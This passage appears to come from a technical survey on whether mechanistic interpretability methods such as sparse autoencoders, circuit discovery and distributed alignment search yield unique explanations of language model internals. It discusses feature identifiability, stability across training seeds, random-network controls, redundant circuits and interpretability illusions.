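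Chen and colleagues also proved that a training method can find the features, which uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee. Their method adjusts the offset of each SAE neuron until the neuron is active on a chosen fraction of inputs. The proof covers a simplified version of the method and assumes random feature directions. It also requires a very wide SAE, with about a million neurons per feature when each input has three equally strong features and neurons are active 1% of the time. Their simulations needed at most three neurons per feature, because neurons that train together learn different features. On the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method gave more consistent features across training runs than TopK, but an SAE with the ordinary sparsity penalty was even more consistent in three of four comparisons.

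### A circle of weekdays

Some features may not be single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

Sparsity doesn't determine a unique set of axes for a continuous circle. Nearly every point on the circle needs two coordinates whichever axes we pick, so rotating the axes within the plane leaves the representation equally sparse. We could also cover the circle with many directions, each covering a short arc, but shifting all the arcs slightly would give an equally good dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, suggest that this is one reason repeated training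 produces different SAE features. They model an activation as a sum of points from a few curved shapes, or manifolds, with single directions as a special case. In Llama-3.1-8B they found such shapes for colour, age and temperature.

They distinguish between capture, where an SAE uses a small group of directions that spans a whole shape, and tiling, where it uses different directions for different parts of the shape. They proved that an ideal sparse solver achieves capture if the reconstruction error is small and the directions are distinct enough. For a shape in a plane, this means every two dictionary directions must have a cosine below 1/3. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle have a cosine of 0.62, so this condition already excludes a tiling by weekday. In practice, they found that SAEs mixed the two solutions, dividing some parts of a shape too finely and covering others several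 times. In synthetic data, they could recover the shapes afterwards by grouping features that were active together.

The circle is also a problem for the atomic theory. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so seven weekday directions in a plane can't all be atomic features if more than one feature can be active. Peng and colleagues reply that correlated strengths can produce a circle even when the directions are unrelated. For example, if the seven weekday features are perpendicular and each day also activates the features for the days before and after it at half strength, the first two principal components show the days in a circle and account for 81% of the variation. The feature directions that produce this circle aren't confined to its plane.

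More recent evidence suggests that the weekday circle isn't continuous. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around it in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each day but quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had reported that the time of day shifts the activation towards a neighbouring day. Gupta and colleagues found that these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving a weekday's activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train, while moving it outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them.

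If the model has only seven weekday states, a dictionary with one direction per day describes them sparsely, and the directions can't be shifted around the circle. This doesn't show that there is only one sparse dictionary for colour or temperature, which vary continuously. Smooth steering is weak evidence that a feature is continuous. Bhalla and colleagues found that outputs changed smoothly as they steered between values of continuous concepts like these, but they reported the same for weekdays. Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they steered close to the output.

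### Too many active features

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE can recover the wrong feature strengths if too many features are active. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simple SAE that has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode. In one example, three features have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). At strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, they produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), from which the SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature, which was the strongest, now appears weaker than the first, and the third appears inactive.

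No method could have recovered the original strengths from that activation, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 produce the same activation. The restricted isometry condition excludes such cases, since the second and third directions cancel. In another of their examples, the directions (0, 1), (0.87, −0.5) and (−0.87, −0.5) instead form a triangle.

| Source of the code | Strengths | Resulting activation |
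|---|---|---|
| True features | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | (0.17, 0.30) |
| SAE | 0.3, 0, 0 | (0, 0.30) |
| Exact sparse solution | 0.4, 0.2, 0 | (0.17, 0.30) |

Here the SAE misses a sparse code that reproduces the activation exactly, although even that code isn't the true one.

Cui and colleagues proved that the best solution is unique and recovers the features in the limit where almost no input has more than one active feature, provided no two directions have a positive cosine. For less sparse inputs, they propose giving less weight to errors in dimensions that mix many features, which made the learned features more interpretable in their experiments.

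### One dictionary, several codes

Two SAEs can also have the same dictionary but activate different features. Nelson and colleagues proved this with a dictionary that contains two perpendicular directions and two more in the same plane. For instance, a dictionary could contain the cat and French directions, plus (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (2, 2) is then the sum of the cat and French directions, each at strength 2, or of the other two directions, each at strength 1.49. Both codes have two nonzero entries, so an encoder could use either pair.

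*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a dictionary whose sparse codes are provably unique because each direction has only a few nonzero entries, arranged so that small groups of directions rarely share them. But this design depends on the coordinate axes, which have no special role in the residual stream's computation. Rotating the stream and the dictionary together would usually remove the required zeros.

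Nelson and colleagues instead apply the restricted isometry condition only to combinations of features that an SAE actually uses, so it can be estimated, and encouraged during training. They proved that, under this condition, two SAEs with small reconstruction error have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, up to order and sign. The proof also assumes that the features occur in varied enough combinations and that, for each combination, their strengths spread over a region with positive volume. They corrected the last assumption after acceptance, when they formalised the proof in Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra and found that the original version was too weak.

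The identifiable SAE, or iSAE, modifies a TopK SAE. It allows negative strengths, so it doesn't need separate directions for opposites, and it penalises violations of the isometry condition. It can also use a different encoder. An ordinary encoder computes a weighted sum for each feature and keeps the largest sums, while this one repeats the process five times, using the previous code each time.

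The table compares independent training runs. Dictionary similarity is the average cosine between matched directions, and code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Dictionary similarity, synthetic | Code overlap, synthetic | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Code overlap, Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
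| With negative strengths | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE with repeated encoding | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

In the synthetic data, the ordinary encoder was clearly too weak. When Nelson and colleagues kept the dictionaries of the SAEs with negative strengths but replaced the encoder with a standard sparse-coding algorithm, the overlap rose from 0.487 to 0.914. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the same change lowered the overlap from 0.631 to 0.398.

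Of the three changes, only allowing negative strengths made the Pythia SAEs more stable. Repeated encoding gave the lowest reconstruction error but the least stable features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The theorem may also imply little about these SAEs, because it guarantees close agreement only when the error is small, and even the best of them failed to reconstruct about 15% of the activations' squared length.

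## Do the same features return when training is repeated?

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Changing the seed changes many of the features the SAE learns. If a model's activations had a single best sparse decomposition and training always found it, a new seed would only change the order of the features.

### A new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the language model Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same text in the same order and differed only in their random seeds. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one-to-one, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They matched the dictionary directions and the encoder weights, which determine when a feature is active, separately. They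 counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

When training was repeated, two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, they shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each one had no match in the other eight.

Features without a counterpart could still be easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description scored 0.865 out of 1 when tested on how well it predicted the feature's activity. The feature was paired with one in the second SAE that responded to short groups of characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would have had no sign that the first feature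 was missing.

Larger SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features across training runs, and so did SAEs that allowed more features to be active at once. Longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the loss function, which has many local minima (solutions that no small adjustment can improve).

Good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE's features would stay the same with more training data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million. The smallest sample was enough for nearly the same reconstruction quality as the largest. But by the same matching rule, an SAE trained on 5 million activations shared 2% of its features with the large one, and an SAE trained on 50 million shared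 29%. Ghosh and colleagues also proved that the features converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes the disputed point, that all the best solutions have the same features.

### A new size

The features an SAE learns also depend on its dictionary size. A larger dictionary can divide one feature into several, which is called feature splitting. In an example that Leask and colleagues cite, a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

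Leask and colleagues developed a test called stitching to find out whether a larger SAE only splits a smaller one's features or also adds new ones. They inserted a feature from the larger SAE into the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it rose, the smaller SAE already represented that information, so adding the feature counted it twice. For GPT-2, features tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of them responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity to its nearest counterparts was about 0.3. The threshold depends on the model, and they used 0.4 for Gemma 2.

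New features could belong to a fixed list that small SAEs learn only in part, but features that break down into other features are harder to reconcile with such a list. To look for them, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each direction using about four of its own 2,304 features. It broke down a rugby feature into parts that included sports, words beginning with R, and Ireland. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five candidates 73% of the time.

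However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions. Rugby may have something in common with sports and Ireland without being a combination of them. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system included Californian cities, which look more like things associated with Android than components of it.

### Ninety-six dictionaries

With only two SAEs, it is hard to tell a feature that returns half the time from one that almost always does. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any direction in that SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. A feature's reappearance rate is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs in which it reappeared.

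The average rate was about 0.75. About half the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about a tenth were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Relatively few lay in between. The average isn't directly comparable with the 30% and 42% above, because this rule ignores the encoder weights and because the models and dictionary sizes differ. Allowing several features to share a partner made almost no difference.

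Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of stable features and groups of unstable features four times as large, because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones damaged both much more. The reconstruction result is weak evidence that the network treats the stable directions as units. SAEs are trained to reduce reconstruction error, so we would expect different runs to agree on whatever reduces it most, even if the network doesn't treat those directions as units.

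Stable and unstable features also had different kinds of descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "wr", and a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 correctly identified a feature's group from its description alone 88% of the time.

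Training for longer didn't remove the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made more difference, as this selection of results shows.

| SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (learns a threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
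| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The most stable SAE in the table is also the worst at reconstruction, so we can't choose an SAE type by stability alone. Stability also varies by model. In Gemma-2-2B, at most 4.2% of features were unstable in any setting, but 46.8% were unstable in one large SAE for Pythia-160M.

### Unstable directions in a stable subspace

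A retrained SAE might miss a direction that an earlier run found because it divides the same region of activation space differently. In the earlier example, the cookery direction lay in the same plane as the cat and French directions, so one activation could represent either cookery or a French sentence about cats. Different runs could recover the same plane but find different directions within it.

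Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the unstable features of different SAEs lie in a shared region. The main directions of variation among one SAE's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other SAEs, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one SAE worked about as well on another. But the unstable features effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones, so we learn little about a feature from knowing that it lies in this region.

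They then built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight randomly chosen features, all at strength 1. SAEs trained on these data with different seeds recovered the 80 features almost every time. The learned features corresponding to the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces they spanned were more alike across runs than chance would predict.

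This shows that crowding features into a plane can produce the pattern seen in GPT-2, but it isn't a clear example of different axes in the same plane. A match at a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees. If each SAE had spread 20 directions around the plane, nearly every one would have had a match, so many of the learned directions probably pointed well outside it.

The data also contained more information about the 20 features than the SAEs extracted. Gerasimov and colleagues took data points where only one unstable feature was active, removed the contributions of the stable features, and grouped what was left into clusters. The cluster centres were noticeably closer to the true features than the SAEs' features were. This worked partly because every feature always had strength 1 and because they knew how many clusters to look for, so it isn't a practical method for language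 models.

Seeds can therefore disagree for two reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes estimation error, where the data determine an answer but the method doesn't find it, from non-identifiability, where the data don't determine an answer. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give an example of estimation error in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Their artificial data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, and about 20 were active at a time. Codes with up to 50 active features are almost certainly unique here, by the spark condition. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

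When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK SAEs recovered 43% of the features, while the other three types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues. So a rare feature that appears in only one run may still be real.

### What counts as the same feature

Some studies report much better agreement. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, used SAEs to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They trained one SAE five times with different seeds and used the Hungarian algorithm with a threshold of 0.7 to match features between every pair of runs. On average, 93.3% matched.

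Venhoff and colleagues trained this SAE with 15 features, not 131,000, on activations averaged over whole sentences. Averaging removes much of the variation between individual words, and with so few features, each has to cover a broad pattern that explains much of the remaining variation. This makes the SAE more like a clustering method, as they acknowledge. They also note that the result fits the finding that smaller SAEs share more features.

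The high rate shows that the team's categories don't depend on the seed, but they do depend on the choice of 15 features. The team compared dictionaries of 5 to 50 features, using a language model to score how clear, complete and distinct the categories were. The gains slowed at around 10 to 20 features. The team trained separate steering vectors to produce each type of reasoning in another model, because SAEs find directions that explain variation, which may not be the ones that cause behaviour.

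Two features with the same direction can behave differently if they are active on different inputs. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether removing paired features from different SAEs had similar effects in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted a feature's contribution from one layer and ran the rest of the model, then did the same with the feature's partner from another SAE. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners.

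This standard is more useful for anyone who wants to edit a model, but it doesn't establish that the model itself uses the feature. Li could predict almost every result from whether the two features added nearly the same vectors at the edited layer, with errors on at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images. Two nearly identical changes will usually have nearly identical effects, even if they don't correspond to anything in particular.

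### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to track the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, after its weights were replaced with random numbers. A probe could still use the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews to predict, to some extent, whether a review was positive.

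In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on their activations. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge where the features were active. The scores for these judgements were often close to those for trained models, especially at larger sizes. They fell to near chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word received a new random vector.

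The features of an untrained network aren't necessarily illusions. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of features, $x = Dz$. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The multiplication changes the features' directions but not their strengths $z$. If a feature of the input is active only on the word "lemon", an SAE can find it again after the multiplication. The label "lemon" is then true of the activations, even though the network has learned nothing about lemons. Heap and colleagues suggest this as one possible explanation, and they also found evidence that random networks can make their inputs sparser.

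They did find that features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models stayed tied to one or a few. They claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs find something more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

SAEs can score well even if their own directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues fixed various parts of SAEs at their random starting values and trained the rest on activations from trained language models. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. In a test of targeted edits to facts, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary SAEs.

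### A stable core or a shared method?

The features that recur across runs may be ones the network really has, while SAEs divide the rest of the activations differently in each run. But they may also recur only because every run uses the same method. In the earlier example of cats and French, principal component analysis returned the same wrong axes every time.

Some reported agreement between runs probably arises because the SAEs started from the same initialization. Paulo and Belrose learned from GemmaScope's developers that all of its SAEs used the same seed, which probably helped other researchers match features between layers. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), over 99.5% of features had their best match at the same position in the second run's list. Independent random starts would put the features in an arbitrary order, so the two runs probably began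 from the same dictionary. Two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs also have the same position in both SAEs, so their figures may overstate how well independent runs agree.

The choice of what to compare can also favour the method being tested. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) trained SAEs on the output vectors of Qwen3.5-2B to find groups of related tokens. A third SAE recovered 72% to 75% of the tokens on which the first two had agreed, compared with 43% to 49% for a method based on nearest neighbours. Because SAEs had selected these tokens, the comparison may have favoured the third SAE.

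The best evidence for a real core of features comes from a control by Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. Its features still had plausible descriptions, but most were unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds. The stable features in the trained GPT-2 must therefore reflect something it acquired in training, since the method doesn't produce the same features from just any activations.

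The stable features could still reflect only GPT-2's word vectors. An untrained GPT-2 gives each of its roughly 50,000 tokens an unrelated random vector, so little in those vectors would lead an SAE with 16,384 features to group the tokens one way rather than another. A control used by Heap and colleagues, which keeps the trained word vectors and randomises everything else, would help test this. If most of the stable features survived in that network, they would be evidence about the vocabulary rather than about what GPT-2 computes by layer 7. If they disappeared, the case for a core of learned features would be much stronger.

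It would also help to apply different methods to the same network. Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often features return within each type of SAE. The use of the same method in every run would be a good explanation for why features return if each method had its own stable set, but a poor one if the stable features of TopK SAEs also appeared in JumpReLU SAEs and in dictionaries from methods that don't reward sparsity.

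The most direct test would use a network whose variables we know, such as the one where a later neuron depends on French alone. We could train SAEs on this network's activations, using several collections of text that differ in how often cats and French occur together. If the stable features always included the French direction, stability would be a sign of what the network uses. If they turned towards the 45-degree axes as the overlap grew, the text would be causing the change, because the network would be the same each time.

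## Do circuits and interventions single out one explanation?

Circuit analysis and interventions test how a network uses its activations, whereas sparse autoencoders only describe those activations, so we might expect these tests to rule out most rival explanations.

Researchers use circuits and interventions in two ways, which Maxime Méloux and colleagues distinguished in 2025. In "where-then-what", they find a circuit that reproduces a behaviour, then work out what algorithm it carries out. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm, then search the activations for its variables. Méloux and colleagues examined every candidate explanation for small networks trained on Boolean functions, which turn yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no output. They found that several circuits, several interpretations of them and several placements of an algorithm all met the field's usual criteria, according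 to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

### Two perfect circuits for the same task

We can see how this happens in a network small enough to check by hand. The task is exclusive or (XOR), where the right answer is yes if exactly one of two inputs, $a$ and $b$, is on. The network has four neurons:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

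Its output is $y = h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$, and it answers yes if $y$ is above 0.5.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $h_1 + h_2$ | $h_3 - 2h_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only $a$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher keeps $h_1$ and $h_2$ and sets the other two neurons to zero. The network's answers are still all correct, so the researcher reports that it detects "$a$ without $b$" and "$b$ without $a$". A second researcher keeps only $h_3$ and $h_4$, also gets all correct answers, and reports that the network detects "at least one, but not both". The two circuits share no neurons. Of the 16 subsets of neurons, six give all correct answers, and these two are the only ones in which removing any neuron causes errors.

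The reports conflict if each researcher claims to have found the mechanism that the network depends on. Both are then wrong, because the network runs the two mechanisms in parallel and still answers correctly if we remove either pair. Removing $h_4$ alone, however, causes a mistake when both inputs are on, because nothing then cancels $h_3$. The full network therefore needs a neuron that one of the perfect circuits doesn't contain.

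The second circuit also has two readings. Its neurons could stand for "at least one" and "both", or they could be adding two binary digits, with $h_3$ as the count and $h_4$ as the carry. If we copy either neuron's value from one input to another, both readings always predict the right yes-or-no answer. Only the exact value of $y$ separates them. When $h_4$ is zero, changing $h_3$ from 1 to 2 raises $y$ by 1, which fits a count but not "at least one".

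*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) used small networks trained on Boolean tasks to study when equivalent circuits arise. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more of them. Some of that increase may come from how we count. If we add an idle fifth neuron to the XOR network, every perfect circuit can include it or leave it out, so the number of perfect circuits doubles to 12 although the network computes nothing new. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. Task complexity mattered much more. Networks trained on simpler tasks had one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. Results on a task as simple as XOR may therefore make the problem look worse than it is for harder tasks.

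### Circuits in language models

The standard test case in language models is a name-completion task. If a sentence says that Mary and John went shopping and stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary", the name that appears only once. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits that do this in GPT-2. They treated the model as a graph of about 32,500 connections between its attention heads and MLP layers. After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first circuit's connections.

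The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each answered perfectly with all other connections set to zero. They shared 96 connections, compared with about 46 expected for two random selections of the same sizes. Removing the first circuit from GPT-2 lowered its accuracy to 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the second circuit was still in place. As with $h_4$ in the XOR network, removing a part can break a model without showing that the part is the only way to do the task.

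Across 20 searches, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that there is no common core. But they found that a shared set of 11 connections could do the task alone with over 90% accuracy, and that set seems to be a common core. They reduced it to a path of three connections, from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, with 86.7% accuracy.

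They argue that none of the three is indispensable, because GPT-2's accuracy stays above 99% when any one of them is missing, though it falls to about 31% when any two are. When they banned all three from the search, they couldn't find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task, but they did find good circuits after separating the prompts by the order of the names. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in each of those sets the right answer is always the first name or always the second. A circuit could succeed by copying the name in that position, without working out which name is repeated.

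Makou and colleagues found different circuits with the same function in a copying task, where the model sees a sequence such as A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using tokens grouped by how common they were in the training data. The circuits for rare tokens were larger and had different connections. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, which suggests that the models don't copy rare tokens by a separate mechanism. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

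A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have found one. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. Separate ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit method detected the difference in structure and function. The copying experiment could still have missed specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

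They also found that a common way of evaluating circuits greatly overstates their accuracy. It keeps every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including those the search had rejected, and this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A circuit that seems to explain a behaviour under this test may work only because of connections that aren't part of the explanation.

### Every subset of twelve neurons

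An essay by the interpretability company Goodfire describes a riddle that Qwen3-32B answers with "Scar", the villain of *The Lion King*. Removing a group of 18 neurons makes the model answer "Simba" instead. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examines how much of such a group is necessary, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, each with 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

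Yavuz used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer here is Simba. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). Yavuz counted the answer as changed if the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the correct one. Replacing 12 random neurons in the same way never changed an answer.

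| Model | Answers changed by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that changed "Scar" to "Simba" | Changed answers that two separate subsets could each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Separate subsets were more common when the model's score for the correct answer was only slightly above its score for the intermediate one. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the gap was below 4, and in 4 of 13 cases where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after looking at the results for Qwen3-1.7B and presents the link as exploratory.

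Arithmetic may explain much of it, because each of the two subsets has to close the whole gap. If the neurons' effects simply added up, the 12 neurons together would need an effect at least twice the size of the gap, which is easier when the gap is small. Yavuz found that the effects were close to additive, though a subset's effect was somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' separate effects. Whether a group looks unique therefore depends partly on how large an effect we require.

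### Why an effect does not fix a role

In another experiment, Yavuz gave a fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B, two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The chosen neurons had similar effects when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and the group also affected new questions. We would expect these results if the neurons stored facts about capitals.

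But when Yavuz gave the same neurons the activations they have on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they could hardly have carried the information that distinguishes Paris from Stockholm. The model depended on their usual level of activity. Setting a neuron to zero can reveal that kind of dependence, but testing whether the network depends on how the neuron's activity varies calls for using its value from another question.

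The same check gave a less clear result for the two-step questions. Activations from an unrelated two-step question typically reduced the preference for the right answer by 85% to 92%. Much of the change from "Scar" to "Simba" may therefore come from disrupting the right answer, and the neurons don't necessarily represent Simba in particular.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a component's causal relevance from its causal role, the operation it performs. In the paper's example, temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain stops its song at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one, so the effect on the song exaggerates what the silenced region itself contributes.

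Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and judge an important attention head unimportant, because later components may partly compensate when the head is ablated. This is known as self-repair. GPT-2 has backup heads for the name task that do little until researchers ablate the main ones. Chen, Jin and colleagues say that their alternative circuits aren't backups, because the circuits are active during normal operation. But running a circuit with everything else switched off can't show how much the intact model relies on it.

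Intervening on several components at once can help distinguish between explanations. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both halves, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. The results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Similarly, removing either pair of neurons from the XOR network does no harm, but removing both pairs does.

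Joint interventions reveal redundancy, but they don't identify which operation a component performs. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component supposedly does, then predicting which later quantities should change, by how much, and which should stay the same. The two readings of $h_3$, for example, lead to different predictions about $y$.

### The interpretability illusion

The algorithm-first strategy often uses distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a direction in the activations such that replacing the value along it in one run with the value from another run changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that such a direction can control a network even if the network doesn't normally use it.

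Their example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three neurons:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

Suppose the input is 1 and we want the network to behave as if it were 5. We can replace $h_3$ with its value from a run on 5, and the output becomes 5. We can instead replace the activation's component along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two neurons, with its value from the same run. This changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. By this test, the variable $x$ is in both $h_3$ and the combined direction.

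But in normal use the first two neurons contribute nothing to the output, because the first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero. The replacement takes the difference between the two runs from the first neuron and writes part of it into the second, which changes the output through a path that the network never uses on its own.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2's name task. They searched layer 8 for a direction that represents which name comes first, once among the MLP neurons and once in the residual stream. The table shows how much each replacement reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that GPT-2 prefers the wrong name on average.

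| What they replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that affects later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, the middle row uses the part of the direction that three attention heads known to copy the name can read. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. Those weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random ones.

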